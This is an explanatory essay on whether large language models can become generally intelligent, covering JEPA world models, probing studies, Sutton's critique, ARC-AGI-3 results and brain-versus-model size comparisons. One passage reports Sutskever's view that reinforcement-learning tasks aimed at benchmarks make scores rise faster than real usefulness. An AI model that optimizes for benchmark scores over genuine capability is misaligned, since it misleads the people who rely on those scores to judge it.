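An LLM deals with uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has perhaps 200,000 entries. A video has too many possible next frames to list this way. The number of possible color images of only 256 by 256 pixels has over 470,000 digits.

The obvious alternative is to have the network output a single predicted frame and penalize the squared difference from the real one. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1). Guessing white gives an average penalty of 0.5, while guessing gray (0.5) gives 0.25, so the network learns to guess gray. Across the whole picture, this produces a blur. LeCun's example, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is a camera panning across a room, where the earlier frames don't determine exactly what will come into view.

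This explains why one method fails, but other methods generate sharp video. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into one plausible frame instead of averaging all the plausible frames. Google's Genie 3 produces photorealistic scenes that a user can walk through. A better objection to such systems is that a scene can look right without being right. Transformer reports that agents can stay in a Genie 3 world for only a few minutes and can do little besides walk and jump. The company World Labs says that Genie 3 and its own video model show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

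Generating every pixel is also wasteful for a system that has to act. A robot catching a falling bottle needs to predict where the bottle will be, but it can ignore the pattern on the carpet.

### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) leaves the pixels out of the prediction. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) sets out a version for robots. A network called the encoder, E, turns the camera image and other readings *o* into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene. A second network, the predictor P, takes this embedding together with a possible action *a* and outputs the embedding it expects next. The robot then performs the action, and the encoder summarizes the new observation *o′*. Training reduces

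‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E).

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the actual one. No part of the system turns a summary back into an image. If the encoder recorded the position of every droplet in a splash, the predictor would keep getting the positions wrong, so training pushes the encoder to keep only what can be predicted.

Without the second term, R, the encoder could give every scene the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. R penalizes summaries that don't vary enough, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Other versions prevent collapse by using a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the targets.

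To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, feeding each predicted summary back in to get the next, and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Errors accumulate in these predictions as they do in a language model's text. V-JEPA 2's robots deal with this by looking again and replanning as they go, so they too depend on correction.

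### What the robots could do, and where AMI Labs stands

After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 needed fewer than 62 hours of robot footage to learn the effects of actions. The researchers then tested it on robot arms in two laboratories, without further training in either one. The averages below come from *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
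| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it | 80% | 65% |

The arm also reached a target position every time when it wasn't holding anything. The samples seem to have been small, since each laboratory's figures are all multiples of 10%. For picking and placing, people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals. Planning in summaries was faster, though still slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels.

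Results have improved since. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the distance to the goal with an estimate of how likely each action is, given the goal. When given a picture of the goal, a real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials with this method, compared with 60 using the usual distance. It completed 94 when given typed instructions, so language seems to be a useful addition to this kind of model.

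These experiments show that JEPA works on short tasks with a few objects, but LeCun's argument requires evidence that LLMs can't learn to do the same. He and Randall Balestriero came closer to a direct comparison in a study posted on October 29, 2026. They claim that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. But supporters of scaling already accept that a smaller model can outperform a larger one if it has better data, as Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. The result would be evidence against LLMs themselves only if the gap remained after both models had trained on the same data.

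LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to pursue the idea, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The Paris-based company aims first at industrial uses, such as controlling factories and engines. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little to judge. World models will also need to be scaled up. Oliver Cameron, who runs the rival company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". *RoboJEPA* (2026) already focuses on scaling up the predictor.

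### Othello boards and New York streets

Researchers can also look inside a network that predicts sequences to check whether it has built a world model, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did in "Emergent World Representations" (2022). They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's pieces. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but 99.99% of the moves the network predicted were legal. Memory can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal moves in those games only 0.02% of the time.

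They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the first network was untrained. They then altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as having changed color. The first network's predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the network was using this internal board to choose moves.

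Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024), where they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, based on taxi rides. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe could usually identify the intersection they had reached. The researchers then applied a stricter test. When two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. A network trained on shortest routes passed this test only about 10% of the time. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets that don't exist, some running over others. When they forced detours at 1% of turns, the share of successful trips fell from almost 100% to about two-thirds.

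Differences in training data may explain why the two studies reached different results. In a random game of Othello, almost any square may affect which moves are legal next, so a network must track the whole board to predict well. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so a network can predict it without learning how to recover from one. Networks that Vafa's team trained on random walks through the city formed a much more accurate map than those trained on shortest routes, and handled detours far better. This suggests that a network learns as much of a world model as it needs to predict its training data. If so, the remedy is more varied data, which *scale plus refinement* already includes.

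In a later study that gives reason for caution, "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. But when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers followed a nonsensical formula instead of Newton's law, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the principle that would have let it handle a related problem.

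These were small networks, each trained on a single kind of sequence, so the results don't directly apply to a model trained on most of what people have written. GPT-6 Astra's record on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about large models, because a system can hardly win such games without some way to predict what its actions will do. But the games take place on a simple grid, so they provide little evidence about physical objects such as wet glasses.

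### Whether networks need explicit symbols

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack a reliable way to apply a rule to any input, an ability more abstract than physical understanding. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes training a simple network to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. A person who is then shown 1111 answers 1111, but the network outputs 1110 because none of its training examples ended in 1. It learned to copy each digit separately instead of learning the rule "output equals input", in which the input is a variable that can stand for anything. Marcus therefore argues for neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with symbolic programs that have variables and rules built in.

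LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning countered in "What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence" (2022) that networks can learn to manipulate symbols, as children learn algebra, without having the ability built in.

The proofs of 2026 largely settle this in favor of Browning and LeCun, at least for mathematics. A formal proof consists of variables and rules, and Lean rejects it if a single variable is out of place. Claude wrote millions of lines that Lean accepted. A network that could only repeat patterns from its training examples could hardly have done that for a theorem nobody had proved.

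Marcus could answer that Lean is a symbolic program, so Claude working with Lean is the hybrid he recommended. That is partly fair, and the combination is far more reliable than the network alone. But Lean only checks proofs, and Claude still had to write the lines that passed. Mathematicians also use proof checkers, and this is not taken as evidence that their brains lack variables. A proof checker fits into the existing sequence of pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it counts as a refinement of that method. The AAAI respondents who favored a large symbolic share may have meant something more thorough.

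Yuan Cao believes that human thought works by continually revising a graph of concepts, and that an LLM can't do this because its parameters are fixed after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March to build a hybrid system that can revise one. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice modeled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and her editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced printable designs for something similar. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so either system could have found the idea in its training data.

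## The objection that current models do not learn as people do

Cao's complaint that an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training is part of a wider objection. Critics say that current models are bad at sample efficiency, continual learning and generalization. A bookkeeper in a new job has all three abilities. After a colleague shows her two or three odd invoices, she can handle others of that type (sample efficiency). In June she still remembers what she learned in January (continual learning). When an invoice resembles nothing she has been shown, she usually does something sensible with it (generalization).

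The complaints are separate. A chess program that learned from every game but needed millions to improve would have continual learning without sample efficiency. Sutskever considers generalization the most basic of the problems, and told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Words and miles

Alex Warstadt and colleagues run a competition to train language models on as much text as a child might encounter. In "Findings of the BabyLM Challenge" (2023), they estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. A keen reader might reach 200 million words, or about 270 million tokens, by adulthood. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 130,000 times as many.

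That ratio overstates the difference, because Qwen3 also learned law, medicine, programming and over a hundred languages. It would be fairer to compare how much text each learner needs to acquire a single skill. On tests of English grammar, the competition's winning model did about as well after 100 million words as a far larger model did after some 2 trillion tokens. But grammar is probably easier to learn than other things a 13-year-old can do, such as planning a trip or spotting a lie, which the competition's small models could not do. In Sutskever's version of the complaint, a teenager knows much less than a model but knows it "more deeply", and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

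Driving is the other standard example. Sutskever, following LeCun, says that a teenager learns to drive in about 10 hours. Many American states require around 50 hours of supervised practice, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven some 20 million miles on public roads, about 13,000 times as far, before it opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020. That figure excludes billions more miles in simulation. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but most of those were ordinary trips with passengers, so they are a poor measure of how much practice the system needed.

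The two learners also reach different levels of skill. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same streets. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. A teenager has also spent 16 years looking at the world before the first lesson. Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. Adjusting for these differences shrinks the gap, but it's hard to see how they could account for a factor of 13,000.

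### Whether evolution did the pretraining

Defenders of LLMs reply that people don't start from nothing. Their ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years seeing, moving and avoiding predators, so pretraining should be compared to evolution as well as childhood. Sutskever accepts much of this argument for vision, hearing and movement.

The size of the genome limits the force of this reply. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so at two bits per letter it holds roughly 775 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, about 2,600 times as much. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that only 8.2% of the genome has a function that natural selection preserves. That leaves some 64 megabytes, much of which is used to build parts of the body other than the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "A critique of pure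 learning" (2019) that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections and must instead contain rules for wiring them.

Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything like the contents of a pretraining corpus, but it could have passed down a good way of learning, a brain layout that suits it, and some instincts about what to pay attention to. The code that defines and trains an LLM fits in a few megabytes, so 64 megabytes is plenty of room for a better method. The reply thus supports the critics, since it implies that people do have a better learning method than present models. It also suggests that the method is compact enough for somebody to find.

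Sutskever reaches a similar conclusion from how people learn mathematics and programming. Evolution can't have prepared people for skills that hardly existed until recently, yet people learn them reliably. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

The argument is weaker than it looks, because people invented mathematical notation and programming languages and kept the ones that human minds could learn. People also don't learn mathematics very fast. A student who does ten exercises on each of 180 school days a year has done over 20,000 after twelve years, and most such students never get far beyond calculus. Still, 20,000 exercises is very few by machine learning standards, and Sutskever is right that evolved knowledge of mathematics can't explain how students learn from so few.

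### Sutton's case against language models

According to Patel, who interviewed him, Sutton thinks no amount of scaling will be enough because LLMs can't learn on the job (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). Sutton also thinks an architecture that could learn on the job wouldn't need a separate training phase.

Sutton begins from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He says predicting text isn't a goal in this sense: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He argues that without a goal there is no ground truth, meaning no standard for judging an output right or wrong. The training text records what somebody wrote in a situation, but not whether writing it was a good idea. When Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked, Sutton answered that the model will not change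 when the prediction turns out wrong.

He also appeals to what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning their particular clients' preferences, which may differ from the average client's.

His alternative is an agent that lives in a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards and keeps adjusting its actions to get more reward. It has a policy (what to do in each situation), a sense of its present state, a model of what each action will lead to, and a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to go from here. The value function lets the agent learn before the final result is in. Sutton's own method for training it, temporal-difference learning, uses the rule

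V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, and V(s′) is that of the next one. The reward received between them is r, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 0.6. There is no reward yet, so r = 0. If γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.51. It can also use the rise of 0.1 to reinforce the capture before the game ends. Sutton thinks people learn the same way while pursuing goals that take ten years, such as building a company.

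The complaints about goals and ground truth are good objections to pretraining alone, but they are much weaker against LLMs that are then trained with reinforcement learning, since a model rewarded for a valid proof has a goal and a checker to test whether it has reached that goal. Patel raised this with Sutton, citing the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a mathematician can compute the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. That distinction is fair, but it is a much narrower claim than that LLMs are a dead end.

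### Whether imitation can be the starting point

Patel's main reply is that imitation gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behavior the model already sometimes produces. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a thousand tries yield about ten successes to learn from. A network that begins by producing random characters would never write a proof worth rewarding.

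Sutton granted that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle. In practice, he said, researchers get attached to it, and their methods are overtaken by ones that learn purely from experience. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, but a Go program knows the exact rules and can play millions of games against itself. There is no way to get that much practice at running a company or a hospital ward in so little time.

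They also disagreed about whether children learn by imitation. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and try things, and that no basic process of animal learning involves imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called this a small addition to trial and error, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. Patel answered that no squirrel has made a semiconductor. That seems to me the right point for this dispute, because the abilities people want from AGI are mostly the ones in that small addition.

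Silver and Sutton propose a research program along these lines in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They want agents that learn over years from their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate for a health coach or exam results for a tutor. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This example supports Patel's view as much as theirs, because AlphaProof started from human work.

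Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a purer test of Sutton's view because it aims to do without human text. If it produced a system that matched LLMs at engineering or medicine, Sutton would have been right about how AI should begin learning as well as where it is heading. So far the evidence favors Patel, since Claude and the OpenAI models behind the proofs of 2026 all began by imitating what people had written.

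### Learning after release

Whatever Sutton's kind of agent learns at work "just goes into the weights". LLM developers mostly keep the weights fixed and give the model somewhere to keep notes. Frieder (2026) describes a typical arrangement in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. His agent plays unfamiliar games and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts it might reuse. The files remain available when the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The model's weights are not trained on the games it is tested on.

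Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of long emails, but they are a poor substitute for practice. A negotiator who has done the job for a year has improved in ways she couldn't write down for her replacement.

Developers can't simply keep training a model, because new training tends to damage what it has already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 by training a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network lost its ability to add one as it learned to add two, since the same connections stored both. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the damage, but doing that separately for every customer would be expensive.

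Some companies do update a model's weights from its use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it retrained its autocomplete model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. However, all users share the updated model, so it learns what programmers in general accept and not how one team works. This retraining also refines the existing sequence of pretraining and reinforcement learning, whereas Sutton wants to abolish the separate training phase, which would be a new principle.

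Sutskever expects continual learning to matter even for superintelligence. He imagines releasing a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which knows little at first and then learns programming or medicine. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn every job at once and pool what they learned, which people can't do. Sutton also expects copying to save a great deal of effort, but warned that a system that absorbs knowledge from elsewhere might be corrupted by it.

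### Practice and transfer

Sutskever explains models' poor generalization by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects developers make this worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He gives the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

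Sutton goes further and says that nothing in gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, makes a network generalize well. When networks do, he credits the researchers who kept changing the setup until it worked. "Grokking" (2022), by Alethea Power and colleagues, partly contradicts him. They trained small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks first memorized the examples, and much later began to get the missing entries right. So gradient descent can find a general rule even when memorizing is enough to fit the examples. But the networks generalized much sooner when the researchers added a penalty on large weights, which is the sort of human help Sutton means.

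### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, built all this into a definition. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he argued that skill at a task proves little, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill,

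intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalization / (priors + experience)].

Priors are what the system starts with. The difficulty is higher the more the task differs from anything in the system's experience. If two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed ten games to learn it and the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent. The Decoder reports that Chollet compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

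Each puzzle in the first two ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. The rules need only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

The foundation's third test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

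### From 3% to 100%

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second test when *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced it. That autumn the winner of the foundation's contest reached 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the 2026 winner's score as 91%. Scores on the third test rose faster.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
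| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Only the adapted setup preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves. Comparing scores across the columns makes the jump from Sol to Astra look larger than it was. A comment by intenex on the forum Hacker News quotes an estimate from the scorecard that Sol would have reached about 30% with the adapted setup. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapted score is arguably the fairer comparison with human performance.

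Zeng and colleagues got a similar effect in July from models already on sale. Their software made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it had seen so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%, compared with 13% without the software. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the public games are easier to prepare for than the hidden ones, and the team reran weak games and kept the higher score. Still, the scores rose without any change to the models' weights, so much of their apparent inability to learn was a failure to keep track of what they had already found out.

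The objection that the researchers supplied the scientific method and the model only followed it doesn't apply to Astra, which didn't need that help. ARC Prize observed it inventing its own shorthand for a game's rules and using it to plan. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this vindication for his long campaign for symbolic world models, but said the key question was how robust the ability is. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 alongside users' complaints about the model's failures.

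### Whether the scores answer Chollet

Chollet had expected a leading model to master the third test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it, but it took six months. In remarks quoted in the same Hacker News discussion, he said that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and would challenge views people had formed using older models. He also reviewed the ARC Prize post that declined to call Astra AGI. The foundation is now preparing a fourth test for early 2027. It is aimed at the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones, which Faisal reports the foundation calls the "invention gap".

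The scores refute the claim that LLMs can't cope with rules they have never seen. It is harder to say whether they satisfy Chollet's definition, because of the denominator in his formula. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning, but a count of actions leaves out the prior reading that Bach objected to and any practice on similar games. It also leaves out a human player's childhood and evolutionary inheritance, though the human has encountered far fewer words than the model.

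Two small networks trained from scratch show that neural networks can learn abstract rules from few examples without the internet's text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a network for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, twelve times o3's score on that test. Both networks can only solve puzzles of this kind.

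Continual learning remains mostly untested. An ARC-AGI-3 game ends within hours, and a model can get through it by keeping notes. A better test would have a model work as a bookkeeper for a year and compare its work in December with its work in January, after subtracting any improvement that came from a newer version of the model.

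## Comparing the brain's synapses with a model's parameters

The human brain can learn in all the ways that critics find missing in language models, so people often judge the size of artificial networks against it. They compare a model's parameters with the brain's synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell signals to another. A synapse resembles a parameter in that its strength changes with learning. The brain has well over 100 trillion synapses, while the largest models with published sizes have 2 or 3 trillion parameters. People have used this comparison to argue that AI will be intelligent once it is big enough, that it is nowhere near big enough, that it lacks something every cat has, and that it already learns better than people do.

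### Where the brain's numbers come from

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. The standard figure had for years been 100 billion, though nobody could cite a study for it. The team ground up the brains of four men in detergent, which destroys cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They then mixed the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, counted the nuclei in small samples, and used a stain to identify those from neurons. Only 19% of the neurons were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which most reasoning and perception depend. Nearly all the rest were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

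Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample of four brains only narrows the average for men to between 73 and 99 billion neurons. A second study used the same technique on five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion. The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men, and nobody has a good explanation. The women's brains were lighter on average, but within that group the heavier brains didn't have more neurons. Roberto Lent, who worked on both studies, defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed how hard it is to study brains after death, though he too advised caution in using such numbers.

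The dispute has little effect on the number of synapses, which researchers have counted separately. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), Tang and colleagues sampled tissue from the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cerebral cortex. They measured the neocortex's volume and stained thin slices of tissue so that synapses showed up under an electron microscope. To avoid counting any synapse twice, they counted only those that appeared in one slice and not in the next. Multiplying the density of synapses by the volume gave an average of 164 trillion for five young men. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) puts the total at about 150 trillion.

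Other estimates for the cortex range from 60 trillion to 360 trillion synapses. The highest appears in *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database. That estimate is based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but the database's editors warn that they couldn't find that number in the study cited for it.

Estimates for the whole brain are guesses based on these counts. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, which takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are spread in proportion to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if they are spread in proportion to energy use. This gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion.

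Most of the brain's 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of inputs. A common mistake is to assume that they all have about 7,000 synapses each, as neurons in the neocortex do, which gives a much higher total of 600 trillion. The cerebellum's roughly 15 million large Purkinje cells would add only 3 trillion, even at 200,000 synapses each. The figure of 150 trillion for the neocortex alone is the best measured of these numbers, so it is the most useful for comparisons.

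### Models with published sizes

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the models' sizes. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the size of Moonshot's 2025 model, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size of its latest one. The figures for DeepSeek come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total as a share of 150 trillion |
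|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.9% |

Comparing active parameters instead would give shares of 0.02% to 0.07%. The total parameter count is the fairer choice, because the brain doesn't use all its synapses at once either. Peter Lennie estimated in "The cost of cortical computation" (2003) that the brain's energy supply may allow fewer than 1% of cortical neurons to be highly active at the same time.

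OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't add GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 to the table. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. A model with less than 2% as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses can therefore come close to the best models, whatever their size.

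### Four conclusions from the same comparison

Some people expect models to become intelligent once they have as many parameters as the brain has synapses. This assumes that one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, and that the number of connections determines intelligence regardless of design and training. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. The rumor spread widely, partly because 100 trillion is also the usual figure for the brain's synapses. Outside estimates later put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters.

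Others take the same numbers as evidence that AI has a very long way to go, because models have only about 1% of the brain's connections. This argument relies on the same equivalence between synapses and parameters, and it also assumes that the abilities in question depend on the other 99%.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a more worrying conclusion in a May 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He said that brains have 100 trillion connections and language models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person, so "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us". Hinton assumes that a learning method is better if it stores more knowledge per connection. He also has to assume that the brain uses its connections mainly for the kind of knowledge he is comparing.

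LeCun reached nearly the opposite conclusion in February 2024, in remarks reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). He multiplied a house cat's roughly 800 million neurons by 2,000 synapses per neuron to get 1.6 trillion synapses, about as many as the largest language models had parameters. "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," he said, but he argued that the models couldn't understand the physical world or plan as a cat does, and that they lack something "conceptually big".

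LeCun is not enthusiastic about counting parameters, but his question is puzzling only if a network with as many parameters as a cat has synapses should be as intelligent as a cat. His figure for a cat's synapses may also be too low. IBM researchers who simulated a cortex on that scale in 2009 estimated that a real cat's cortex has about 6 trillion synapses, nearly four times his figure. By their estimate, even Kimi K3.1 Pro has less than half as many parameters as a cat's cortex has synapses.

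Hinton and LeCun disagree mostly because they look at different abilities. Hinton looks at knowledge of facts, where models far outdo people. LeCun points out that cats cope with the physical world better than models do. A single ratio of synapses to parameters can't explain both results.

### How much a synapse and a parameter can store

In "Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity" (2015), Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how much information a synapse might store. They reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and looked for places where one nerve fiber made two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so they should have the same strength. Their sizes, which correlate with strength, were almost identical. From the small differences within pairs and the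 roughly sixtyfold range of sizes across the block, the researchers calculated that synapses could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which corresponds to about 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26).

If human synapses are similar, the neocortex can store 150 trillion × 4.7 bits, or about 88 terabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a format that uses about 4 bits per parameter. At that size, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. The brain's capacity is therefore about 63 times larger, which is only slightly more than the 54 times found by counting connections, so treating a synapse as one parameter is a reasonable approximation for raw storage.

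However, a network's storage capacity differs from the amount of knowledge it holds. For "Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and measured how many of the facts the models could recall. Well-trained models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, Kimi K3 could hold 5.6 trillion bits, or 700 gigabytes. It probably holds less, because storing each parameter in 4 bits reduced the amount in their tests.

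The psychologist Thomas Landauer made a comparable estimate for people in "How Much Do People Remember?" (1986). He used experiments on how much people retain of what they read, see and hear, and concluded that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. His experiments didn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle. By these figures, the brain has 63 times the model's capacity but less than a thousandth of its knowledge. Either Landauer missed nearly everything people know, or most of the brain's capacity is used for something other than storing facts.

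This supports Hinton's observation that models store more knowledge with fewer connections, but not his conclusion about the learning algorithm. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times, and stored roughly half as much after 100 times. A person can remember a new neighbor's name after hearing it once or twice. Kimi K2 was also trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, some 57,000 times as many as a keen reader encounters by adulthood, so a better algorithm isn't needed to explain its greater knowledge.

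In a 2014 online question-and-answer session, Hinton gave a reason for the difference. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, so people have far more parameters than data. Such a learner gains little from packing facts into few parameters, but a great deal from learning from few examples. The reverse is true for a developer with plenty of text and expensive chips. A learning method can be "better" in either respect, and Hinton's comparison measures only how tightly it packs facts.

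### Other differences between synapses and parameters

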